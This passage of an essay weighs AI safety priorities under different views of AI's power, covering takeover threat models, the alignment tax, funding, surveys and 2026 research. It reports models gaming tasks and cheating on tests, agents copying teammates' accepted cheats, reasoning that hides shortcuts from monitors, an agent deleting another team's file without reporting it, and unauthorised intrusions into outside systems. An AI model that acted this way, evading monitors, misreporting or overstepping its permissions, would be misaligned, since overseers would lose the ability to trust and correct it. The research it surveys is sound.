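Today's models already behave differently depending on what they believe about oversight. *Why do models task game* (2026) examined models that exploit loopholes in a task instead of doing what the user wanted, and found that DeepSeek v4 Pro was influenced by its beliefs about whether anyone was overseeing it and how capable the grader was. Exploiting a loophole is very different from plotting a takeover, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere if that behaviour depends on what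 the model believes about the test.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, by Kevin Baum (2026), explains how ordinary training could produce this. Developers reward an AI for completing its task and penalise it when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In a simple version, breaking the rule adds *g* to the expected reward, the monitor catches a violation with probability *q*, and the penalty is *P*. Training favours breaking the rule whenever *g* > *qP*. If *g* is 20 points and *P* is 100, the monitor has to catch more than one violation in five for training to favour following the rule. More training can make the AI better at avoiding the monitor, which lowers *q*. Better monitors help, but Baum warns of a contest in which losing “even once” may be unacceptable if AI can do enough harm.

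Gradual progress makes the first critical try easier. The last harmless system would be very similar to the first dangerous one, so a method that worked on the harmless system would be more likely to work on the dangerous one. People could also use slightly weaker AI to watch the new system. And some AIs might misjudge their chances and act too early, as Sotala's rival AIs do, which would warn people.

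Even if progress were gradual, there would be a first system that could take over. People might not recognise it, because its chances of success would depend on how many copies were running and what machinery they controlled, as well as on its intelligence. Gradual progress could also create more occasions when a safety failure could lead to a takeover. If 50 successive systems each had an independent 1% chance of taking over, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 40%.

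The argument depends on the takeover premise. If no AI could ever gain irreversible control, people could correct most failures after they happened, and gradual progress would give them many chances. The main exceptions would be disasters such as an engineered pandemic, because even the first one could kill too many people for us to rely on learning from it.

### The alignment tax

Even a reliable method for making AI safe is of little use if developers don't adopt it. The alignment tax is the extra money, time or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Sometimes the tax is negative. For example, a programming assistant that fakes its test results is a bad product, so the developer gains more from fixing it than it spends. Companies have much less reason to pay for protection against dangers that their customers will never notice.

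Competition makes it more likely that some developer will neglect safety. Suppose each developer of a dangerous system has an independent 10% chance of skipping the extra work needed to make it safe. With five developers, the chance that at least one skips it is 41%, and with 20 it is 88%. The chances also wouldn't be independent, because a company that sees a rival skip this work has more reason to skip it too.

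Slow progress affects the risk that a company will skip safety precautions in two opposite ways. A company that stops for a month to take precautions loses much less ground to its rivals than it would if progress were fast. But slow progress also gives more companies time to build comparable systems, and just one that skips the precautions could cause harm. Laws that apply to every company could solve this problem, and research that makes precautions less burdensome would reduce it even without new laws.

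Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes how competition may have affected Anthropic. In 2023, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place. In February 2026, it replaced this with a more flexible framework of roadmaps, risk reports and outside oversight, saying the strict version had proved unworkable. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, called Anthropic by far the most responsible company but thought that even the safest company couldn't stay safe in a race. One would expect this change if the tax had become too high, but Anthropic's explanation could also be true, since it is hard to define in advance exactly when a model becomes dangerous.

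### What happened in 2026

So far, Shlegeris has been right that problems would appear in systems too weak to take over. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on tasks in which unintended actions could earn a high score. All the models took such actions at non-negligible rates in most of the eight settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. Baum discusses a more serious case, in which an AI model launched an unauthorised cyberattack even though it seemed to understand its safety instructions. The attack was part of a breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

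A training run at Google supports Wentworth's point that training can hide a problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In one small run, which wasn't part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while references to them in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

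These figures imply that for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and that the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often. The problem was hidden, as Wentworth expected, but a company also found, explained and published it, as Shlegeris would have predicted.

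Companies could more easily miss a problem that appears only when AIs work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), AI agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Their instructions were not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An OpenAI model working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then gave copies of it a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

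Catching the cheat helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the cheat was accepted. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

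But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results provide little evidence of how often cheating would start by itself in real workplaces. They do bear on whether Karnofsky's millions of copies could act together, because bad behaviour can spread by imitation without any secret agreement. However, copying a way to pass a test is much easier than carrying out a joint plan to seize power.

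Outside researchers and AI companies now often work on these problems together. In December, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper has authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, including Shlegeris. In 2022, he imagined early researchers in “a weird collaboration across time” with the people who would one day align powerful systems, and he has now written this paper with some of those people.

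### Money and people

AI safety is no longer a tiny field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that total spending was about $9 million in 2017. The main outside funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is probably too high, because some money passes through two funders and the $1 billion from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also covers other catastrophic risks. Even half of that figure would be about 100 times the 2017 total.

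AI companies' spending on their own safety research is harder to determine. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people work full-time on AI safety in companies, research organisations and universities, at a cost of $550 million to $1.3 billion a year, but this is a rough guess. Some companies also support outside research. Manifund reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in the UK. A joint fund that leading developers and philanthropists set up in 2023 is much smaller, at just over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

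All of this is small compared with what companies spend on building AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, most of which probably goes on data centres.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside funding for AI safety | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion expected |
| The four companies' capital spending | $376 billion | About $699 billion, if the last quarter matches the third |
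| Capital spending for each dollar of safety funding | About $660 | About $380 |

AI safety work is less neglected than it was in 2025, but good projects still go without money. If each doubling of annual funding buys about the same amount of progress, an extra dollar in 2026 buys roughly a third as much as it did in 2025. Yet in a $1 million round of small grants that closed in July, Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and only 33 projects received anything. In September, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invited people to start new safety organisations because there were “critical, unsolved problems that no one owns”. If Shlegeris is right, total funding matters less than how much of it goes to problems that companies would otherwise leave alone, such as AI that behaves well only when there are signs that someone is watching.

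Funding for AI safety might not last through a slow takeoff. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next large increase depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several major donors are also heavily exposed to the value of AI companies. One commenter on the essay saw at least a 10% chance that this value would fall drastically within two years. Another suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would be worth much less in such a world. That would be true if the slump meant that dangerous AI was never coming, but if it only delayed the same systems by ten years, safety researchers would lose much of their funding just when they had gained the time to use it.

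## What changes if AI's power stays modest

AI could become more capable for decades without gaining decisive power over anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, predict roughly this because they think people can prevent AI's growing capability from turning into power. There would still be accidents, surveillance and criminals using AI, so some safety work would be worth doing. But the best mix of work would be different, and a few measures designed for superintelligence could do harm.

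### A world of slow adoption

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress into three stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and organisations change how they work so they can use them. A breakthrough can transform the first stage suddenly and do little for the other two. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around electric power and retrain workers.

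Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, and some fields, such as programming, have since adopted AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, but many doctors use ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Their prediction is more plausible for systems that a hospital has to buy, test and take responsibility for than for a chatbot that a doctor can consult without approval.

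The main obstacle in their account is reliability. Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It used existing antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, so some of the cases it flagged were ones doctors had already spotted. Small error rates matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. To reach 90%, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time. METR's time horizons are based on a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept for work such as payroll.

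Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people and organisations to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of telling AI what to do and checking the results. They prefer regular audits, automatic cut-offs, and designs that let people undo what a system has done. They oppose having a person approve every decision, because that person would soon start approving everything without checking, or the organisation would lose to a less careful competitor. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced automatic cut-offs called circuit breakers, which halt trading.

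Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces will be the main thing keeping AI under human control, since "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." That is true only while human supervision reduces errors. If an AI made fewer mistakes alone than with a person checking it, the same market forces would push companies to remove the person, and this world would start to resemble the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission, because a loss of human control might do the most damage there.

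### Resilience instead of restriction

Resilience is a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run).

One reason is that a model often can't detect whether a request is harmful. Someone planning to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask one AI to summarise the employee's public posts and another to write a friendly email. Neither request is suspicious by itself. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whichever AI the attacker used, if any. Similarly, laboratories that sell genetic material can screen orders for dangerous sequences without knowing where a customer got the idea.

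Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions would last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI, by contrast, are public knowledge, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Governments would have to control more and more of what people can build and publish to keep dangerous abilities out of everyone's hands. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could make these controls useless, and society would have few other defences.

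Narayanan and Kapoor cite two precedents from computing. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. In the second case, free programs have for years searched software for flaws faster than any person could, and they have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. Both examples are encouraging, but in each case society could survive the mistakes it made. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers had the advantage for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

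Narayanan and Kapoor's most serious charge is that restrictions would make a world of modest AI more dangerous by concentrating power. If only a few companies could offer advanced models, thousands of products would share the same weaknesses, like the Microsoft Windows computers that worms spread through in the 2000s. Fewer researchers could examine the models. The few companies and governments with access would also have more power over everyone else, which Davidson and colleagues describe as one route to a coup. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some safety measures would give power to the AI itself. For example, a chatbot could judge its users' intentions better if it had access to their search history, but a hacker who broke into it would then have that history too.

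They would rather spend the effort on four groups of measures:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets;
- giving governments more technical expertise and requiring developers to be more open;
- building early-warning systems, reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers;
- promoting competition, including through open-weight models, and spreading oversight among several regulators.

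These measures need no emergency powers, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little about them. Resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend money and cooperate, which the US government does badly. Restricting a few companies is much easier for a president than coordinating all of this.

### If the takeover premise is true

Narayanan and Kapoor think the first three groups of measures would help however AI develops. They acknowledge that the fourth could “risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence”. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course, but a change of course would affect only later models, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

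Resilience also works by limiting damage and recovering from it. A country can recover from a wave of fraud or even a bad epidemic, but by definition it can't recover from a takeover. If AI could take over, defences spread through society might still slow it down. But they would have to succeed the first time, and many of them would probably rely on other AI systems that might have the same flaws.

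Slow adoption could also make resilience harder to achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt a new technology. A hospital has to find the money, choose a product and train its staff before it can use one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke through a simulated company network. The network's design had passed a security review, and the testers had deliberately left no way in. If attackers can use such abilities years before most hospitals have matching defences, society will be most vulnerable just after each advance, even if no AI ever seeks power.

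Restrictions might not do much better, because if open-weight models are only months behind, a ban on releasing the newest ones delays their spread by only months. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the urgent task is to prepare defences for when the restrictions fail. Someone who expects superintelligence soon might reply that a few months could be long enough to discover that a system is dangerous before it spreads. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right but rejects their reasoning, arguing that because AI is abnormal, the West must not slow down its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. So people can support resilience and still expect AI to become far more powerful than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

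Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject multiplying losses by probabilities, as the worked example does, because they think nobody has a sound basis for the probabilities. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Research that could similarly resolve the uncertainty about AI takeover would be valuable to both sides. This is harder for AI because astronomers could measure the asteroid years before it arrived, while the AI systems that researchers would need to study don't exist yet.

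### Agents that cheat

Modest AI would still fail in ways that researchers can measure today. One such failure is cheating, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the task properly, or breaks a rule to finish it. In December, the testing company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

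In one run, an agent had to free up space on a computer system that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

The wide range of rates is good evidence that developers can reduce cheating. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The exact ranking is less certain because there are few scenarios. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

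Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of tasks, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks, assuming it cheats independently on each one. The rate may also be higher in other conditions. Vaid found that, on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of agents cheated if they had previously seen a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

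None of these rates measures serious harm. Most cheating probably wastes somebody's time or money. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Its AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures. The harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the AI Security Institute warns that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage.

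### Software flaws

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. According to The Next Web, 45% more vulnerabilities were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, the security firm VulnCheck counted 495 flaws that attackers were first seen using in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the same period, down from 1.9% a year earlier, and implies that about 35,000 were published.

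The Next Web also reports that attackers used 10% more flaws than in the previous six months, so the percentage of flaws that they used fell only because the number of published flaws rose much faster. Still, there is little sign so far that AI has caused a surge in attacks to match the surge in discoveries. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* found that attackers had used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI tools, attackers had used 14.

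But these counts include only attacks that someone noticed, and they treat every flaw alike. One flaw in a program that runs thousands of power stations could do more harm than all the others together. Defenders are also taking longer to fix flaws. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time rose from 32 to 43 days, and that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a flaw. Finding flaws with AI makes people safer only if someone fixes them. If AI's power stays modest, more money for fixing software at schools and hospitals might therefore do more good than better tools for finding flaws.

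### Novices in a laboratory

Many people fear that AI will help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The best public experiment on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. The tasks used harmless materials and represented parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025 without the usual safety filters.

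Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the hardest task, and both groups said YouTube had helped them most. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is much practical knowledge an AI can't write down.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warn against treating the result as a worst case. Today's models are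 much more capable, the trial did not cover trained biologists, and a novice who used AI every day for a year might learn to get more out of it. On the other hand, the participants didn't have to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory, which would be a serious obstacle for a real attacker.

The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 chatbots made novices dangerous, and to repeat the experiment with newer models. Each repetition would be useful even if AI can never take over, because the results would help governments decide how strictly to control dangerous materials.

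### Whether companies would do this work anyway

If companies would prevent these harms to protect their profits, donors and governments could spend their money elsewhere. Whether companies would do so depends largely on who is harmed. They already have good reason to fix faults that would drive customers away, such as faked test results. But when an agent breaks into the computer of someone who isn't a customer, the company has no business from that person to lose.

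Suppose a safeguard would cost a company $20 million and prevent $100 million of damage. If all the damage would fall on customers, who would leave or demand compensation, the company gains by paying for the safeguard. If $90 million of it would fall on strangers who can't make the company pay, the company would spend $20 million to save itself $10 million. A law that made the company liable for all the damage would make the safeguard worth buying again, as long as the victims could prove who caused the damage.

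Self-driving cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a market that rewards safety. Waymo was the most cautious of four companies and became the leader in safety, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was about to shut down. But they say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so this is partly an example of regulation working. Crashes are also easy to trace to a car. Social media companies faced much less pressure over the harms people blame on their feeds, because researchers can't agree on what the feeds caused.

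Better information can improve the market for agents. Companies choosing an agent can't easily find out how often it cheats, but Gray Swan's rates let them compare products. That may push developers to reduce cheating that annoys their customers, but it will do less about agents that serve their customers well at other people's expense.

Companies sometimes investigate harm to outsiders even when no law requires it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases, found no others as serious, and informed everyone affected. Concern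 for its reputation may explain some of this effort, but other companies may care less, and outsiders can rarely tell when a company has not looked.

The threat of lawsuits is also weakest for the largest disasters. A company worth $5 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay for at most 1% of the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a very powerful company could bring down civilisation before its carelessness put it out of business. So if AI's power stays modest, donors should leave most ordinary reliability work to the companies and concentrate on harms to outsiders, particularly large harms that are hard to trace.

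### How each kind of work fares

The programme in the worked example saved far fewer lives in the normal world than in the others, and so would most safety work. The table therefore compares five kinds of work with one another. "Gains" means the work would deserve a larger share of a safety budget if people knew they were in the normal world, and "loses" means a smaller share.

| Kind of work | Takeover possible | Gradual loss of control | Modest power |
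|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Gains: one misaligned system could do permanent harm | Loses: people can lose influence even if every AI does what its user asks | Loses: companies fix most of the faults that customers notice |
| Interpretability (studying how a model works inside) | Gains: it might expose an AI that behaves well only until it can win | Keeps: it could help people check whether AI advisers are honest | Loses: people can usually judge a tool by its results and correct it after a failure |
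| Dangerous-capability testing | Keeps: it could give warning of the first system able to take over, unless the system hides its abilities | Loses: the danger comes from dependence on AI, which these tests don't measure | Gains: defenders learn which attacks to prepare for |
| Security | Keeps: it protects models from theft and makes it harder for an AI to spread | Loses: it can't help much when people hand over the work willingly | Gains: criminals and hostile states with AI are among the main dangers |
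| Limits on development | Gains: researchers get more time before a mistake becomes permanent | Gains: workers and voters get more time to act while the economy still needs them | Does harm: limits delay the benefits of AI and concentrate power |

These judgements are about typical projects, and there are exceptions. Alignment research that stops agents from harming outsiders would keep its value in a world of modest AI, because companies have little reason to pay for it. Limits on development could also do harm in the middle column if they applied only to some companies and left the rest with even more control over the economy.

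Limits on AI will be the hardest choice for people who are unsure how powerful it will become, because a strict licensing system could prevent a takeover if AI becomes capable of one, but could entrench a few companies if its power stays modest. Milder limits carry less risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think voluntary tests before a model's release could be useful if they gave defenders time to prepare for its new abilities. During a delay of a few weeks, hospitals and software companies could use the model to find and fix their own security flaws before attackers got it. The delay would do little harm if AI's power stays modest, and would provide some protection if AI turns out to be more dangerous, though a few weeks would not be long enough to solve alignment.

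## Whether people who doubt the takeover premise back safety work

If safety work were worth doing only because AI might take over the world, people who think it can't should see no point in the work. Their opinions are therefore a rough test of how much the work's value depends on the takeover premise. If even they want more of it, they must either see some other reason for it or be less sure of their scepticism than they sound. Their support can't show that the work is useful, because they could be wrong about that too.

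### A joint statement from both sides

In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in listing what they agreed on, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. At a two-day workshop that July, Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

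They all think nobody has solved alignment, and AI systems will often be misaligned in ways that tests don't detect. They want investment in research on aligning current and future systems, including ways to monitor a model's written reasoning, study how it works inside and supervise it on tasks that people can't easily check. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They think today's systems should not have independent control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. They also agree that very rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and want governments to watch for it.

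Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of the normal technology view, support much of the same research as people who fear a takeover. But they may support some of it in case they are wrong. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be mistaken, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Watching for secret self-improvement makes most sense as a precaution against a future they don't expect. Keeping AI away from nuclear weapons makes sense even if they are right, because an unreliable system could start a war by mistake.

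Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful, but expect other ways of controlling AI to help manage its effects too. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but think alignment is extremely important for strong AGI because they expect the other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

They also disagree about whether strong AGI is near. When they wrote the statement, Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They don't think a company could create strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models bigger, because the AI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit the pace. But they accept that if strong AGI arrived and people put it to use within a decade, the normal technology view would have failed or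 stopped being useful. So the dispute is mostly about whether such systems are coming soon, and much less about whether they would be dangerous.

Events in 2026 have already overtaken some of the forecasts that both sides shared.

| Shared forecast in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI won't be able to work alone for long periods | Overtaken in software, where METR found that public models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours |
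| In early 2029, AI still won't be able to discover new science independently | Overtaken in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that had been open for decades |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | No longer shared, since Lifland and colleagues now think it could well arrive before 2028 |
| AI might still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Still open |

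In all these mistakes, both sides underestimated how quickly AI would improve. That should make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident about the distant future, but it doesn't refute their claim about power, because an AI can prove a theorem without money, machinery or anyone's permission.

### What AI researchers want

Surveys cover far more people, but they rarely include a direct question about whether AI could take over, and the closest substitute is usually a question about extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2023. In one question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause “human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species”. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI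 Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and 70% of respondents said more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. They defined such research as work aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its abilities.

Some of the 70% who wanted more safety research must have thought extinction unlikely. On a question that everyone received, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 42% gave less. Even if all of the 58% wanted more safety research, another 12% of respondents must have come from the less worried 42%. So at least 29% of the less worried group wanted more, assuming that the random subset who answered the question about priorities resembled the rest. The true figure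 is probably higher, since it is unlikely that every worried researcher did.

The same researchers were also concerned about other dangers. Of eleven possible dangers, the most widespread concern was the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. Grace and colleagues also asked about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, and the median respondent thought only one, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not.

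Other surveys suggest that takeover is seldom researchers' main worry. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers described their concerns in their own words, and only 3% were most worried about existential risk. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5%, because someone can give a disaster those odds and still worry more about harms they can already see.

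The most direct evidence comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 academics, engineers, safety researchers and graduate students.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
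| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

The first two shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must think both that others exaggerate the danger and that researchers should still take it seriously. Respondents from industry were more inclined than safety researchers to call the risks overstated, but they rejected the complaint about wasted time slightly more firmly. There were only 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, so the difference on wasted time could easily be chance.

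People who thought AGI was too distant to worry about were more likely to agree that safety work wastes time, but the correlation was modest, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. If support for safety work depended entirely on expecting powerful AI, the correlation should have been much stronger.

Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded. Those already interested in safety may have been more willing to answer. Who is surveyed can greatly affect the results. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of the extinction question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among AI researchers.

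Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which ran the larger survey, has received money from effective altruism funders, and that some researchers think this may have influenced how it framed the extinction questions. The framing matters less for the 70% figure, because that question didn't mention extinction. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which addresses a separate concern about who took part.

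### Sceptical forecasters and AI's eventual power

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that hardly anyone changed their mind. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

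Ignorance doesn't explain the gap, since the typical sceptic in this exercise spent 80 hours on it and both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. Field found that experts who knew less about AI safety were less concerned, and suggested that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

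The groups also largely agreed on how capable AI would become. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people.

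The institute traced the disagreement to four long-term questions: how soon AI will far exceed humans in every relevant area, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, and how well society would respond. Only the first two concern AI's power, so a sceptic could accept that AI might become powerful enough to take over and still think a disaster unlikely.

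The gap was much smaller over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. Many sceptics found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. Their doubts give them a reason to see safety work as less urgent, but not to see it as pointless.

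Both groups also said that tests of dangerous abilities could change their minds. One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. Even so, the institute expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

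The institute now also surveys a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes more than 10% of the world's people to die within five years. These are the experts' median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
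|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
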